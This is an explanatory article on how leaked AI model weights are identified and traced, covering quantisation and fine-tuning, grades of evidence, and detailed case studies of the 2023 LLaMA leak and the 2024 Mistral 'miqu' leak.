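# Leaked AI Model Weights and How Their Sources Were Traced

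## Leaked weights and the three questions a trace must answer

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random values, runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts every number a little each time, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Whatever the model learns is in the weights. A weight leak happens when people the developer did not authorise get the weights, by any route. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counted at least one definite leak of a leading model and possibly a second, neither of which anyone could undo. The two cases are Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Tracing a leak means finding out where the leaked copy came from.

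### Why the file is enough

According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture to run the model. The architecture is the plan that fixes the order in which the computer multiplies and adds the numbers, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a trained model.

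The holder of the file also needs nothing further from the developer. A company that offers its model over the internet can monitor customers' requests and close their accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" and contrasts it with a stolen training method, which is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it.

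The LLaMA leak showed that running a leaked model can take little equipment. The computer scientist Simon Willison ran the version with 13 billion weights on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The largest models need far more equipment. RAND put their files in the terabytes, which makes copying slower and easier to notice. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

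Once other people have the file, the developer cannot get it back, because each of them can make more copies. Meta sent takedown requests when users put LLaMA on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, but Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could still download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. It promptly withdrew the code, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Weights can be copied just as easily. A trace therefore cannot undo a leak, but it can help the developer find the weak spot and perhaps someone to hold responsible.

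### How a leaked file comes to differ from the original

A developer saves copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Two checkpoints of the same model hold similar but different numbers, and a leaked file may come from an early one that the developer never meant to release.

People who pass a model around also change it. The commonest change is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers often keep weights as 16-bit numbers, which leaves room for 65,536 different values. With 4 bits there is room for 16. Suppose the 16 permitted values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and take three weights:

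- 0.4137 becomes 0.4
- −0.2291 becomes −0.2
- 0.0562 becomes 0.1

The quantised file holds only the whole numbers 4, −2 and 1, plus the step size. Practical methods usually choose a separate step for each small block of weights, which keeps the errors down. Quantisation shrinks a model with 13 billion weights from 26 gigabytes to about 6.5 and usually makes it slightly worse. Nobody can reverse the rounding, since 0.4 might have been anything between 0.35 and 0.45. One LLaMA user very probably used quantisation to fit the version with 65 billion weights onto a single Nvidia A100 chip. At 16 bits that model takes up 130 gigabytes, and the A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory.

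The other common change is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Imagine a model with a single weight, 0.500, which it multiplies by its input. Given 2, it outputs 1.0, but the person training it wants 1.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.0 − 1.2) × 2 = −0.8, so the error falls as the weight rises. Training raises the weight by a small step, here one hundredth of the slope's size, to 0.508, and the model now outputs 1.016. Real fine-tuning repeats this over many examples and up to billions of weights, and most weights typically end up close to where they began. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way, by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. *Matching Pairs* (2023) addresses the reverse problem, working out which base model a fine-tuned model came from.

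Both changes make a trace harder. An investigator who compared a quantised file with the original byte by byte would conclude that they had nothing in common. Quantising can also erase small differences left by fine-tuning that would have helped the investigator. With steps of 0.1, for example, the fine-tuned 0.508 and the original 0.500 both round to 0.5.

### Who holds copies, and how they get out

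The developer's own researchers and engineers have access to a model's weights because they train the model and keep it running. Cloud companies hold copies when the developer rents their machines. Some developers send weights to outside researchers. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to applicants it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. Some developers also give early customers a copy to run on their own computers. A developer can limit how many people can read the file. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require that access, because staff can run the weights through an interface without copying them.

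Weights can leak by four routes. One is through a recipient, meaning a person or organisation that holds the weights with the developer's consent, who passes them on. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed a leak on an employee of an early customer. In such cases the leak happens somewhere the developer does not control, and the developer's records end at delivery.

An insider may take the file. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some insiders act for themselves, but according to RAND, attackers may also bribe or extort an insider, or place a candidate in a job at the target company.

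The file may also go out by mistake, for example if somebody sets the storage folder that holds the weights to public. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes wrong settings and forgotten, less secure copies. Such an error can be ordinary, as when Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the company appears to have uploaded all of the original code to a public software library, where only the finished version belonged. This kind of leak is the easiest to trace because the file sits under the developer's own account.

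Finally, an outsider may break in by exploiting faulty software, stealing a password or entering the building. A stolen password makes the leak harder to trace, because the developer's logs will record an employee opening the file, just as they would if the employee had taken it.

### Leaks of other things

News reports use "leak" for several events in which no weights get out. The Claude Code leak exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for the "harness", the software around the model that instructs it in using other tools. Nolan notes that it did not expose the Claude model's weights. Days earlier, Anthropic had leaked close to 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of a model known internally as Mythos. A competitor can learn from either leak but cannot use it to run Claude.

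Unauthorized access to a running model can be mistaken for a weight leak. In April 2026 a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from previously leaked knowledge of the company's practices. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. By these accounts, the group used the model where it was already running, so Anthropic could stop them by closing their access, which would not work if the weights had leaked.

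Distillation, in which somebody trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, is a borderline case. RAND counts it among its 38 methods because the imitation may capture much of what the original can do. But no copy of the file leaves the developer, so the question of whose copy it was doesn't arise. It is also not a leak when a developer publishes its weights on purpose, as Meta has done with later Llama models.

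### Which model, whose copy, which person

When a file that seems to be a leaked model turns up, an investigator has to answer three questions: which model it is, whose copy it was, and who leaked it. Identifying the model requires comparing the file, or the answers it produces, with a model of known origin. Identifying the copy requires either some difference between the copies the developer handed out or a record of where each one went. Finding the person is closer to ordinary detective work, using accounts, access logs and witnesses. The questions don't have to be answered in this order, since a confession could answer all three at once.

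In this invented case, a trace succeeds at its first step but goes no further. A company called Halden has trained a model with 13 billion weights and sent the same file to twelve universities. A 6.5-gigabyte file then appears on a file-sharing site. A Halden engineer guesses that it is a 4-bit version of the model, rounds the company's own checkpoint in the same way and compares the two lists of numbers. The lists match throughout. If the 16 possible values were equally common, two unrelated lists would agree on a given hundred weights about once in 10^120 tries. Real weights bunch around zero, which makes chance agreement more likely, but a match across 13 billion weights leaves no reasonable doubt that the file is Halden's model.

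She cannot trace the leak any further by analyzing the weights, because all twelve universities received identical copies. The same weights are also on Halden's own servers, where forty employees can read them, and on those of the cloud company that rents Halden its machines. The download log shows only that all twelve universities fetched the file, and a university that did nothing wrong may have had its copy stolen. If Halden had put a per-copy mark in each file, a small hidden difference for each recipient, and the mark had survived the rounding, she might have traced the leak to one university. Even then, she might not have been able to identify the person responsible, for example if thirty people there used the server through one shared account.

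### Three grades of evidence

Public claims about the source of a leak rest on evidence of very different strength. The most common evidence is the developer's own statement. A developer can check logs and distribution lists that outsiders cannot see, but it also has customers and a reputation to protect. After the Claude Code leak, an Anthropic spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That may well be right, but readers could not verify that there had been no breach.

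Some inferences by outsiders are strong, such as those from comparing two weight files, which anyone with both files can repeat. Others are guesses from circumstance. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought the Claude Code leak looked as if someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. Paz and Anthropic both attributed the leak to human error but disagreed about how it happened, and only Anthropic has the records that could settle the question.

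A court's finding carries the most weight because the accused can contest the evidence before anyone rules on it. But it covers only the charges before the court, and it can be overturned. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors said Ding had taken information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, so the case concerned stolen know-how, not leaked weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret verdict stand. The judge found too little evidence that Ding meant the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s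 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

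## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta reported that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. Meta let selected outsiders download the weights, whereas Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through websites and programming interfaces.

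According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta accepted applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form, and those Meta approved had to accept a noncommercial licence. Within a week anyone could get the weights without applying.

### The torrent

A user called "llamanon" posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at around 9:45 p.m. Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March 2023. It was then still 2 March in India, Europe and the Americas, but already 3 March in China and Japan. Other accounts give 3 March, and may have taken that date from a request made on LLaMA's GitHub page that day.

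The user llamanon posted a torrent, which describes a set of files by listing a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, for each piece. People's computers download the pieces from one another instead of from a central server, so Meta could not stop the spread by having one machine shut down.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and the project's owners can accept or refuse it. As a joke at Meta's expense, a user proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's own page, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The user also included the Google form that people were using to apply for access. A second proposal soon followed, with a link to another set of the weights.

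### The download link inside the torrent

The best account of what happened next comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher whose GitHub username is shawwn. The torrent was going to take Presser more than 16 hours to download, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One was a script containing a working link to Meta's server. Presser concluded that Meta had sent this link to an approved applicant, who had accidentally included it in the torrent.

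The link was much faster than the torrent. Presser, writing as shawwn (2023), reported speeds of up to 220 megabytes per second in *llama-dl*, the page of instructions he published with his own version of the script. He downloaded all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, in 19 minutes and 21 seconds, an average of about 200 megabytes per second. At the 11 megabytes per second he measured for the torrent, the download would have taken about six hours.

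Presser also checked that the torrent and Meta's server held the same files. He pointed a torrent program at the copy he had downloaded from Meta, and the program began sharing it with other users immediately, which it could do only if every piece matched its checksum. This match is strong evidence that llamanon's files were the real LLaMA.

He then announced the link on Twitter, where he posts as theshawwn. The tweet's ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to about 04:35 UTC on 5 March. Meta soon disabled the link. Presser copied the weights to Cloudflare's storage service, which doesn't charge for downloads. About 90 minutes after he started, the copy was ready and his script pointed to it.

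| Event | UTC | California time | Hours since the 4chan post |
|---|---|---|---|
| llamanon posts the torrent | Thu 2 March, about 16:15 | Thu, 8:15 a.m. | 0 |
| Presser announces the link | Sun 5 March, 04:35 | Sat, 8:35 p.m. | 60 |
| Presser reports the link closed | Sun 5 March, 08:43 | Sun, 12:43 a.m. | 64 |
| Presser's copy is ready | Sun 5 March, 09:58 | Sun, 1:58 a.m. | 66 |

Presser told The Verge that Meta had closed the link within two hours of his announcement, but the times in the table allow for about four. He may have noticed the closure late, or he may have counted from when he published the script, since shawwn, in *llama-dl*, dates the closure to "a couple hours" after that. Either way, Meta acted within hours of the link becoming public.

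### What the delay suggests about Meta

The link worked for about 64 hours after llamanon's post, and nobody publicised it for the first 60. Those hours included two full working days in California. Anyone could have found the link by looking through a partly finished download. The simplest explanation for why it kept working is that nobody at Meta had looked inside the torrent, or that whoever did missed the link.

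Alternatively, Meta may have found the link early and left it open. The torrent was already spreading, so closing the link would not have brought any copies back, and a working link would have let Meta record who used it. Under this explanation, the traffic changed on Saturday night. Presser had just invited the public to download the weights, and each full download took 235 gigabytes from Meta's servers.

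A third possibility is that the link expired, but the timing makes this unlikely. If the link had been due to expire at a random moment during those 64 hours, the chance that it would expire in the last four was about one in sixteen.

Presser thought nobody else had noticed that the link still worked, but he could hardly have known, because anyone who had the torrent also had the script and could have used it without telling anyone.

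### Could Meta have identified the leaker?

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier code in the model and that the code existed specifically to catch leakers, but it gave no source for either claim. Presser's account is more limited and easier to check. He found a link in a script that came with the weights, and did not describe any mark in the weights themselves. Companies also use personal download links to keep out people they have not approved, so Meta may have been able to trace the leaker without having planned for it.

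Matching the link to a person would work roughly as follows. When Meta approved an applicant, its system would generate a long random code, put it in a web address and store it with the applicant's name, email address and approval date. An investigator would then copy the code from the leaked script and search the list for it. If every applicant received a different code, the search would return one name. The list would also have been short, because Meta must have issued the link in the six days between the announcement and the 4chan post. Getting the leaked link would take longer than the search, which takes seconds.

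Presser thought that Meta could do this and said he would be "shocked" if it didn't. But he had no access to Meta's systems, and he said only that the approval process "probably" worked this way. He also could not tell from a single link whether every applicant had received a different one. If Meta had sent the same link to everyone it approved on a given day, a match would have identified a group of people instead of one.

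As in the Halden example, a match would not necessarily identify the leaker. If an approved student had kept the downloaded folder on a shared server, anyone with access could have made the torrent, and it would have included the script with the student's link. Someone might also have broken into the student's email or applied under the student's name. Naming the student without checking these possibilities would risk a false accusation.

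If all applicants received identical weights, the weights in the torrent do not show which link they came from. A careful leaker could have downloaded them through one link and put another person's link in the torrent to mislead Meta. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a forgotten script is a much more ordinary explanation. Meta could have tested the possibility by checking its server logs, if it kept them. The logs should show a large download through the link the leaker used before 16:15 UTC on 2 March, along with the internet address that made it. Downloads after Presser's tweet would not help, because strangers were using the published link by then.

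Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the company was sending such links to outside researchers. This is reasonable but not proof, since an employee with internal access to the weights would not have needed to apply for a link but could still have obtained an applicant's.

The method depended on the leaker's carelessness. Llamanon could have removed the link by deleting one small file, whereas a per-copy mark is part of the weights themselves.

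### What Meta said and did

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers. The spokesperson did not identify these people, and the remark could refer to the leak, to false applications, or to both. Meta also said it would not give up its open approach to AI research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

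Meta's visible efforts went into removing copies of the weights. It sent takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March. Clément Delangue, the site's chief executive, shared a similar notice from GitHub and warned users not to upload the weights.

Two weeks later, on 20 March, OpSec Online told GitHub on Meta's behalf that the project containing Presser's script infringed Meta's copyright (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). OpSec alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. Each held a short script and some instructions. The weights were in Presser's Cloudflare copy and in the torrent, and the notice mentioned neither. OpSec asked GitHub to confirm that it had taken "appropriate actions" against Presser's account, but did not mention the leaker or the link that Meta had closed.

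Presser's project has since returned to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can dispute a copyright claim, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The project may have come back this way, though Meta could also have withdrawn its notice. A lawsuit would have carried some risk for Meta, because it would have had to persuade a judge that copyright covers model weights, which no court had then decided.

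Meta has never publicly named the person who leaked LLaMA, and nobody has reported a lawsuit, criminal charge or other penalty against that person. The trace may still have succeeded. Meta could have matched the link within minutes and dealt with the matter privately, for example by complaining to the recipient's university. It could also have decided that a public accusation would lose it too much goodwill among researchers. Presser similarly predicted that Meta would harm its reputation in the field if it pursued people who merely used the link.

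### The senators' letter

On 6 June, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked what Meta had done to prevent the weights from spreading and what it had done after the leak, including any takedown notices. They gave Zuckerberg until 15 June to answer.

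The answers would have shown outsiders how many people could have leaked the model. The senators did not ask who had leaked it or whether Meta had tried to find out. They criticized Meta, arguing that its protections were so thin that the company "should have known" the model would spread, and they put the word "leak" in quotation marks.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told employees at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to open research. Some researchers thought the senators were overreacting. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that he did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He said that LLaMA was smaller than the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model with 40 billion weights.

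Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. Blumenthal brought it up at a hearing on 25 July, seven weeks after sending it, but did not mention an answer from Meta. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he says that the first LLaMA "was leaked or it was somehow made known".

### Did Meta mind?

Blumenthal's wording suggests he suspected that Meta was happy to see LLaMA spread. Some evidence supports this. Every approved applicant received a complete copy of the weights, and little besides a licence stopped them from sharing it. The torrent link also stayed on LLaMA's own GitHub page. Simon Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, was still directing readers to the link after 10 March, more than a week after the leak. Meta could have asked GitHub to remove it, as it did with Presser's script on 20 March.

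A leak could also have benefited Meta by giving it the wide use that comes with open release while letting it blame somebody else for any misuse. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. In June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July with weights that the public could download and, in many cases, use commercially.

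The evidence on the other side is mostly what Meta did in March. Either Meta or an automatic limit closed the link around midnight on a Saturday, and Meta hired a company to pursue copies of a script. These steps would make little sense if Meta had simply wanted the model to spread, but they were fairly cheap and none affected the torrent. Closing the link saved Meta the cost of serving 235 gigabytes to each stranger. Meta used the takedown notices to defend the noncommercial licence, which people who got the weights from a copy had never accepted.

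Meta's open release of Llama 2 in July is weak evidence of what the company wanted in February, when it could have published LLaMA's weights but chose to screen applicants instead. The July decision could easily have been a result of the leak. By then, Meta had much less to lose by opening its next model, since outsiders already had the previous one, and it had seen how quickly developers built on LLaMA.

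Meta may well have expected some copies to leak and decided that the benefits of sharing were worth the risk. The claim that it arranged the leak is much stronger, and no known document or witness supports it.

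## The Mistral leak of January 2024

Mistral, a Paris company founded by former Google and Meta researchers, gave away the weights of some models and charged for access to others. It released Mistral Medium, its strongest model at the time, on 11 December 2023 (Mistral AI, *Mistral Medium 1.0*, 2023). The public could use it only through Mistral's own service. Seven weeks later, a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, and many people who tried it suspected it was Mistral Medium.

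### From upload to confirmation

VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model, under the name "miqu-1-70b", around Sunday 28 January 2024. TechBriefly (2024) gives the same date. The software company Second State (2024) wrote on its blog that the upload had happened six days before, which would be 25 or 26 January. On the day of the upload, an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan, the message board where LLaMA had leaked ten months earlier. VentureBeat suggested that this user might have been Miqu Dev.

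The page that held the files, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three versions of the model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were heavily quantised, since a model with about 70 billion weights takes up roughly 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In a short description, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, the uploader called it the "first model in the potential series", recommended some settings and wrote that it used Mistral's prompt format, but did not mention who had trained it.

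By Tuesday 30 January, other people were testing and converting the model. A user called 152334H converted the largest file to 16-bit form, which made the model easier to study and fine-tune with standard software. Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a listing from a company that hosts models, dates the conversion to that day. Some people called the result an unquantised version, although the conversion could not restore the precision lost in quantisation.

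On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. The post's ID dates it to 16:55 UTC, about three days after the upload.

### What tied the file to Mistral

Before Mensch's post, outsiders could judge the model's origin only from the file and its description. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". That reading turned out to fit, but it was weak evidence because an uploader can call a file anything. The name also sounds like that of Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, and somebody later added a video called miku.mp4 to miqudev's page.

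The prompt format was slightly better evidence of the model's origin. A prompt format is the set of markers showing where the user's request begins and ends, and a model usually answers worse if the markers differ from those it was trained on. Users could therefore test the format the uploader described. But Meta's chat version of Llama 2 used nearly the same markers, and anyone who fine-tunes a model can choose Mistral's.

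The benchmark scores attracted the most attention. A user called N8 Programs ran the 41.4-gigabyte version on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in a dialogue, and reported a score of 83.5, higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. Another user, anton, found that miqu came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation. 152334H measured about 74% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

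But TechBriefly reported that miqu did worse on four German data-protection exams than Mixtral, a model Mistral had released for free. Miqu answered 17 of 18 questions correctly and ignored an instruction to reply only "OK", while Mixtral answered all 18 correctly and followed the instruction.

The model's high scores made a hoax unlikely, since a prankster could not easily have produced a model this good, but they did not identify its maker. It scored higher than Mistral Medium on EQ-Bench, which counted slightly against the popular theory that it was a quantised copy of that model, since quantisation should lower scores a little. However, one test run on one person's computer is too noisy to settle the question.

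Some people who had used both models noticed that miqu answered in much the same way as Mistral Medium, though less well on hard problems. This was stronger evidence than a similar exam score, which many models can reach, because separately trained models seldom share habits of phrasing. The uploader wrote that miqu worked with 32,000 tokens at a time, the same figure Mistral AI lists for Mistral Medium, while Llama 2 could handle about 4,000. But Mixtral also handled 32,000, and other developers had already extended Llama models to such lengths by training them further.

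The file's similarity to Llama 2 was the easiest clue to verify but the hardest to interpret. 152334H's rebuild ran in software written for Llama models, and an earlier version of the instructions had users load Llama 2's tokeniser, which splits text into numbered fragments. Miqu would have produced gibberish if it had used a different numbering, so it almost certainly shared Llama 2's vocabulary as well as its architecture. But Meta had published Llama 2's weights and thousands of people had built on them, so the clue was at least as consistent with a hobbyist's model as with one of Mistral's.

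### A deliberate release or an imitation

The clues made some connection with Mistral likely, but they left two other explanations open.

Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. Mistral had released models in a similar way before. It announced its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a bare torrent link, as 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* describes. It did the same with Mixtral on 8 December, and Willison called the missing explanation "a neat marketing trick". A planned leak would have put the same file on the same website, so examining the weights could not rule one out.

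The way the files appeared was better evidence against a planned release. Mistral had posted the earlier links from its own account, and it published a full description and an open licence for Mixtral three days after the torrent. The miqu files came from an unknown account, without a licence and only in quantised form, as one would expect if somebody had passed on a copy made to run on a company's own computers.

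The other possibility was that somebody had bought access to Mistral Medium, collected many of its answers and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. Smol AI's *CodeLLama 70B beats GPT4 on HumanEval*, a digest of discussions among AI developers, records a debate over whether miqu was Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned Llama 2. Such an imitation would explain the name, the prompt format, the kinship with Llama 2 and the familiar phrasing. It would explain the scores less well, because imitations tend to copy a model's style more easily than its ability. Matching the length of text miqu could handle would also have taken extra work. Neither objection was decisive, and seven weeks was long enough to make an imitation.

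Comparing answers more carefully would not have helped much. When 152334H gave the same request to the rebuild and to the file it came from, the two outputs matched for 22 words and then diverged. Quantisation and small software differences are enough to cause this, so even a true copy of Mistral Medium would soon have produced different text from the original. Settling the matter required comparing miqu with Mistral's own weights, which only Mistral and its customers had.

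### What Mensch confirmed

Mensch confirmed that the model was Mistral's, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a version of "an old model we trained and distributed quite openly". He explained that Mistral had retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, because it wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". The main training finished on the day Mistral 7B came out, about four months before the leak.

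There is good reason to believe the model was Mistral's. A company gains little by falsely admitting that a customer lost control of its weights, and the origin Mensch described explains the relationship to Llama 2 that 152334H's rebuild had already shown. The admission did bring Mistral some favourable publicity when VentureBeat took Mensch's closing "stay tuned!" as a hint that the company had a model as good as GPT-4 or better.

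He did not confirm that the model was Mistral Medium, although Second State wrote that many people read his post that way, and it also called the file "mistral medium". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* described it more cautiously as an older model built from Llama 2. Mistral Medium may have been a later version of the same model, which would explain why the two gave similar answers. Mistral has not clarified how they are related.

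Mensch also described the leaked version as "quantised (and watermarked)", which doesn't identify who quantised it. If Mistral did so before delivery, the company could have put the watermark directly into the rounded weights. If the customer or the leaker did, the watermark had to survive the rounding.

Mensch's term "watermarked" is ambiguous. It can mean either a mark unique to each copy or an ownership fingerprint, a hidden trait that is the same in every copy. A fingerprint would have let Mistral recognise its model in an anonymous file, but not tell one customer's copy from another's. Mensch did not explain which kind he meant, and news reports repeated the word without clarifying it. He also did not claim that the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

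### How Mistral might have found the customer

Mensch named no method, so any account of the trace is a reconstruction. There are three likely routes.

The first possible method is a per-copy mark. The only evidence for it is the word "watermarked", which Mensch put in brackets. The timing fits, since Mistral could have read a mark soon after downloading the file, but three days was also long enough for other methods. Mensch may have mentioned the watermark to warn other customers, whether or not it helped trace the leak.

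Mistral could have traced the leak without any identifying mark if only a few customers had the model. Mensch wrote of "a few" customers, and the model's age would have shortened the list further, because Mistral had kept training and had presumably sent newer versions to customers who joined later. If five companies had received this version, Mistral could have contacted each of them. But his remark that the company had distributed the model "quite openly" suggests that more people had copies than "few" implies, or that Mistral had not kept strict track of them.

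Finally, the customer or the employee may have owned up, though nobody has said so publicly. This would best explain why Mensch attributed the leak to an over-enthusiastic employee. A mark or a list would have led only to a company, so he must have heard about the employee from somebody or guessed. His mild wording would also suit a case in which the customer had already apologised.

The routes could also have been combined, with a mark or a list leading Mistral to the customer and the customer then finding the employee through its own records. Mistral might instead have asked Hugging Face who owned the uploader's account, though nothing suggests that it did.

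The statement that a customer's employee leaked the model therefore rests on Mensch's word alone. Outsiders could check the model's relation to Llama 2, but nobody outside Mistral has seen the evidence about who leaked it. Mensch was in a good position to know, and his answer embarrassed one of his own customers, but it also moved the blame away from Mistral's staff and security.

### Mistral leaves the file up

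Meta had responded to its leak with takedown requests. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the miqu model's description on Hugging Face, titled "Might consider attribution". The edit, which VentureBeat mistakenly called a comment, expanded the text from under 500 bytes to about 8.5 kilobytes. Nearly all of the addition seems to have been a picture drawn in block characters, presumably Mistral's logo. The proposal drew 106 comments on Hugging Face. Later versions of the description are about as long as Mensch's, so the uploader appears to have accepted his joking edit.

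Others took the leak more seriously than Mistral did. In a thread titled *Report*, a user asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI, and warned that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent. Most replies were hostile. Several people promised to reupload the file or share it by torrent. One pointed out that Mistral didn't seem to care and urged Hugging Face to ask the company before acting.

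All three versions were still on miqudev's Hugging Face page about ten months after the upload, and a later copy of the page still gives commands for downloading and running them. By then a takedown would have achieved little. 152334H's page alone came to list 25 fine-tuned versions of the rebuild and 50 merges, which combine its weights with those of other models. 152334H had used a home-made licence to try to forbid merging.

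Mistral had reasons to be relaxed about the leak. The model was old by the standards of the time, and the company had already sold access to a newer one. Its reputation also rested partly on giving weights away, so pursuing users would have looked odd. Mistral did not request a takedown, but that did not give people permission to use the model, and the company did not license it, at least in the weeks after the leak. People on the miqu page asked what they could legally do with it, and one asked Mensch to make it open source.

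The uploader does not seem to have been scared off either. On 4 February, four days after Mensch's statement, the miqudev account closed myzz's *455*, a proposed edit to the page. If Mistral had already identified the person behind the account, it had not made them stop using it. The employee and the uploader may also have been different people, and Mistral may have found only the employee.

Mistral never publicly named the customer or the employee, and neither has given a public account of what happened. No lawsuit, criminal charge or dismissal has become public.

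## Checking that a leaked file is genuine and which model it is

Without Mistral's own weights, outsiders could only guess who had made miqu. An investigator in that position can still learn a lot from the file, usually by starting with the easiest checks.

### Checksums, configuration and tokeniser

The quickest check is to compute the file's checksum and compare it with that of an official copy. If they match, the files are identical, because different files have practically no chance of producing the same checksum. Presser compared the LLaMA torrent with Meta's server this way. A mismatch is little evidence that the leak is fake, because changing a single weight, quantising the model or splitting the same weights into a different number of files gives a completely different checksum. For an unreleased model, normally only the developer has an official copy to compare with.

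Most models come with a tokeniser and a configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. These can quickly rule out a candidate, since a model with 32 layers cannot be a plain copy of one with 80. They cannot confirm a candidate, because anyone can reuse a published configuration. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes software for tracing a model's parentage and uses OpenLLaMA to test for false matches, because it has the same dimensions as LLaMA but was trained independently. Models with different numbers of layers can still be related. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, was made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

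### Running the model, and the risk of malware

If the model loads and writes sensible text, it must have been trained, since random weights produce gibberish. This test rules out the crudest hoaxes, but an openly released model under a new name would also pass.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because a copy of a genuine model can be faulty. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash NVFP4 + FP8, with DSpark MTP stages* is a 4-bit copy of a real model that writes fluently but gets arithmetic and factual questions wrong, probably because of a fault in the quantisation. Loading without an error is even weaker evidence, because a model with random weights can also load. cyijun2k's *DeepSeek-V4 Tiny Random NVFP4* is a tiny model of this kind, published for debugging with commands for running it on a server.

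Running an unknown model is also dangerous. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examined weight files on Hugging Face that ran commands as soon as a user loaded them, reading sensitive files and connecting to outside servers. The files used an older format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a header describing them, so it is much safer to open.

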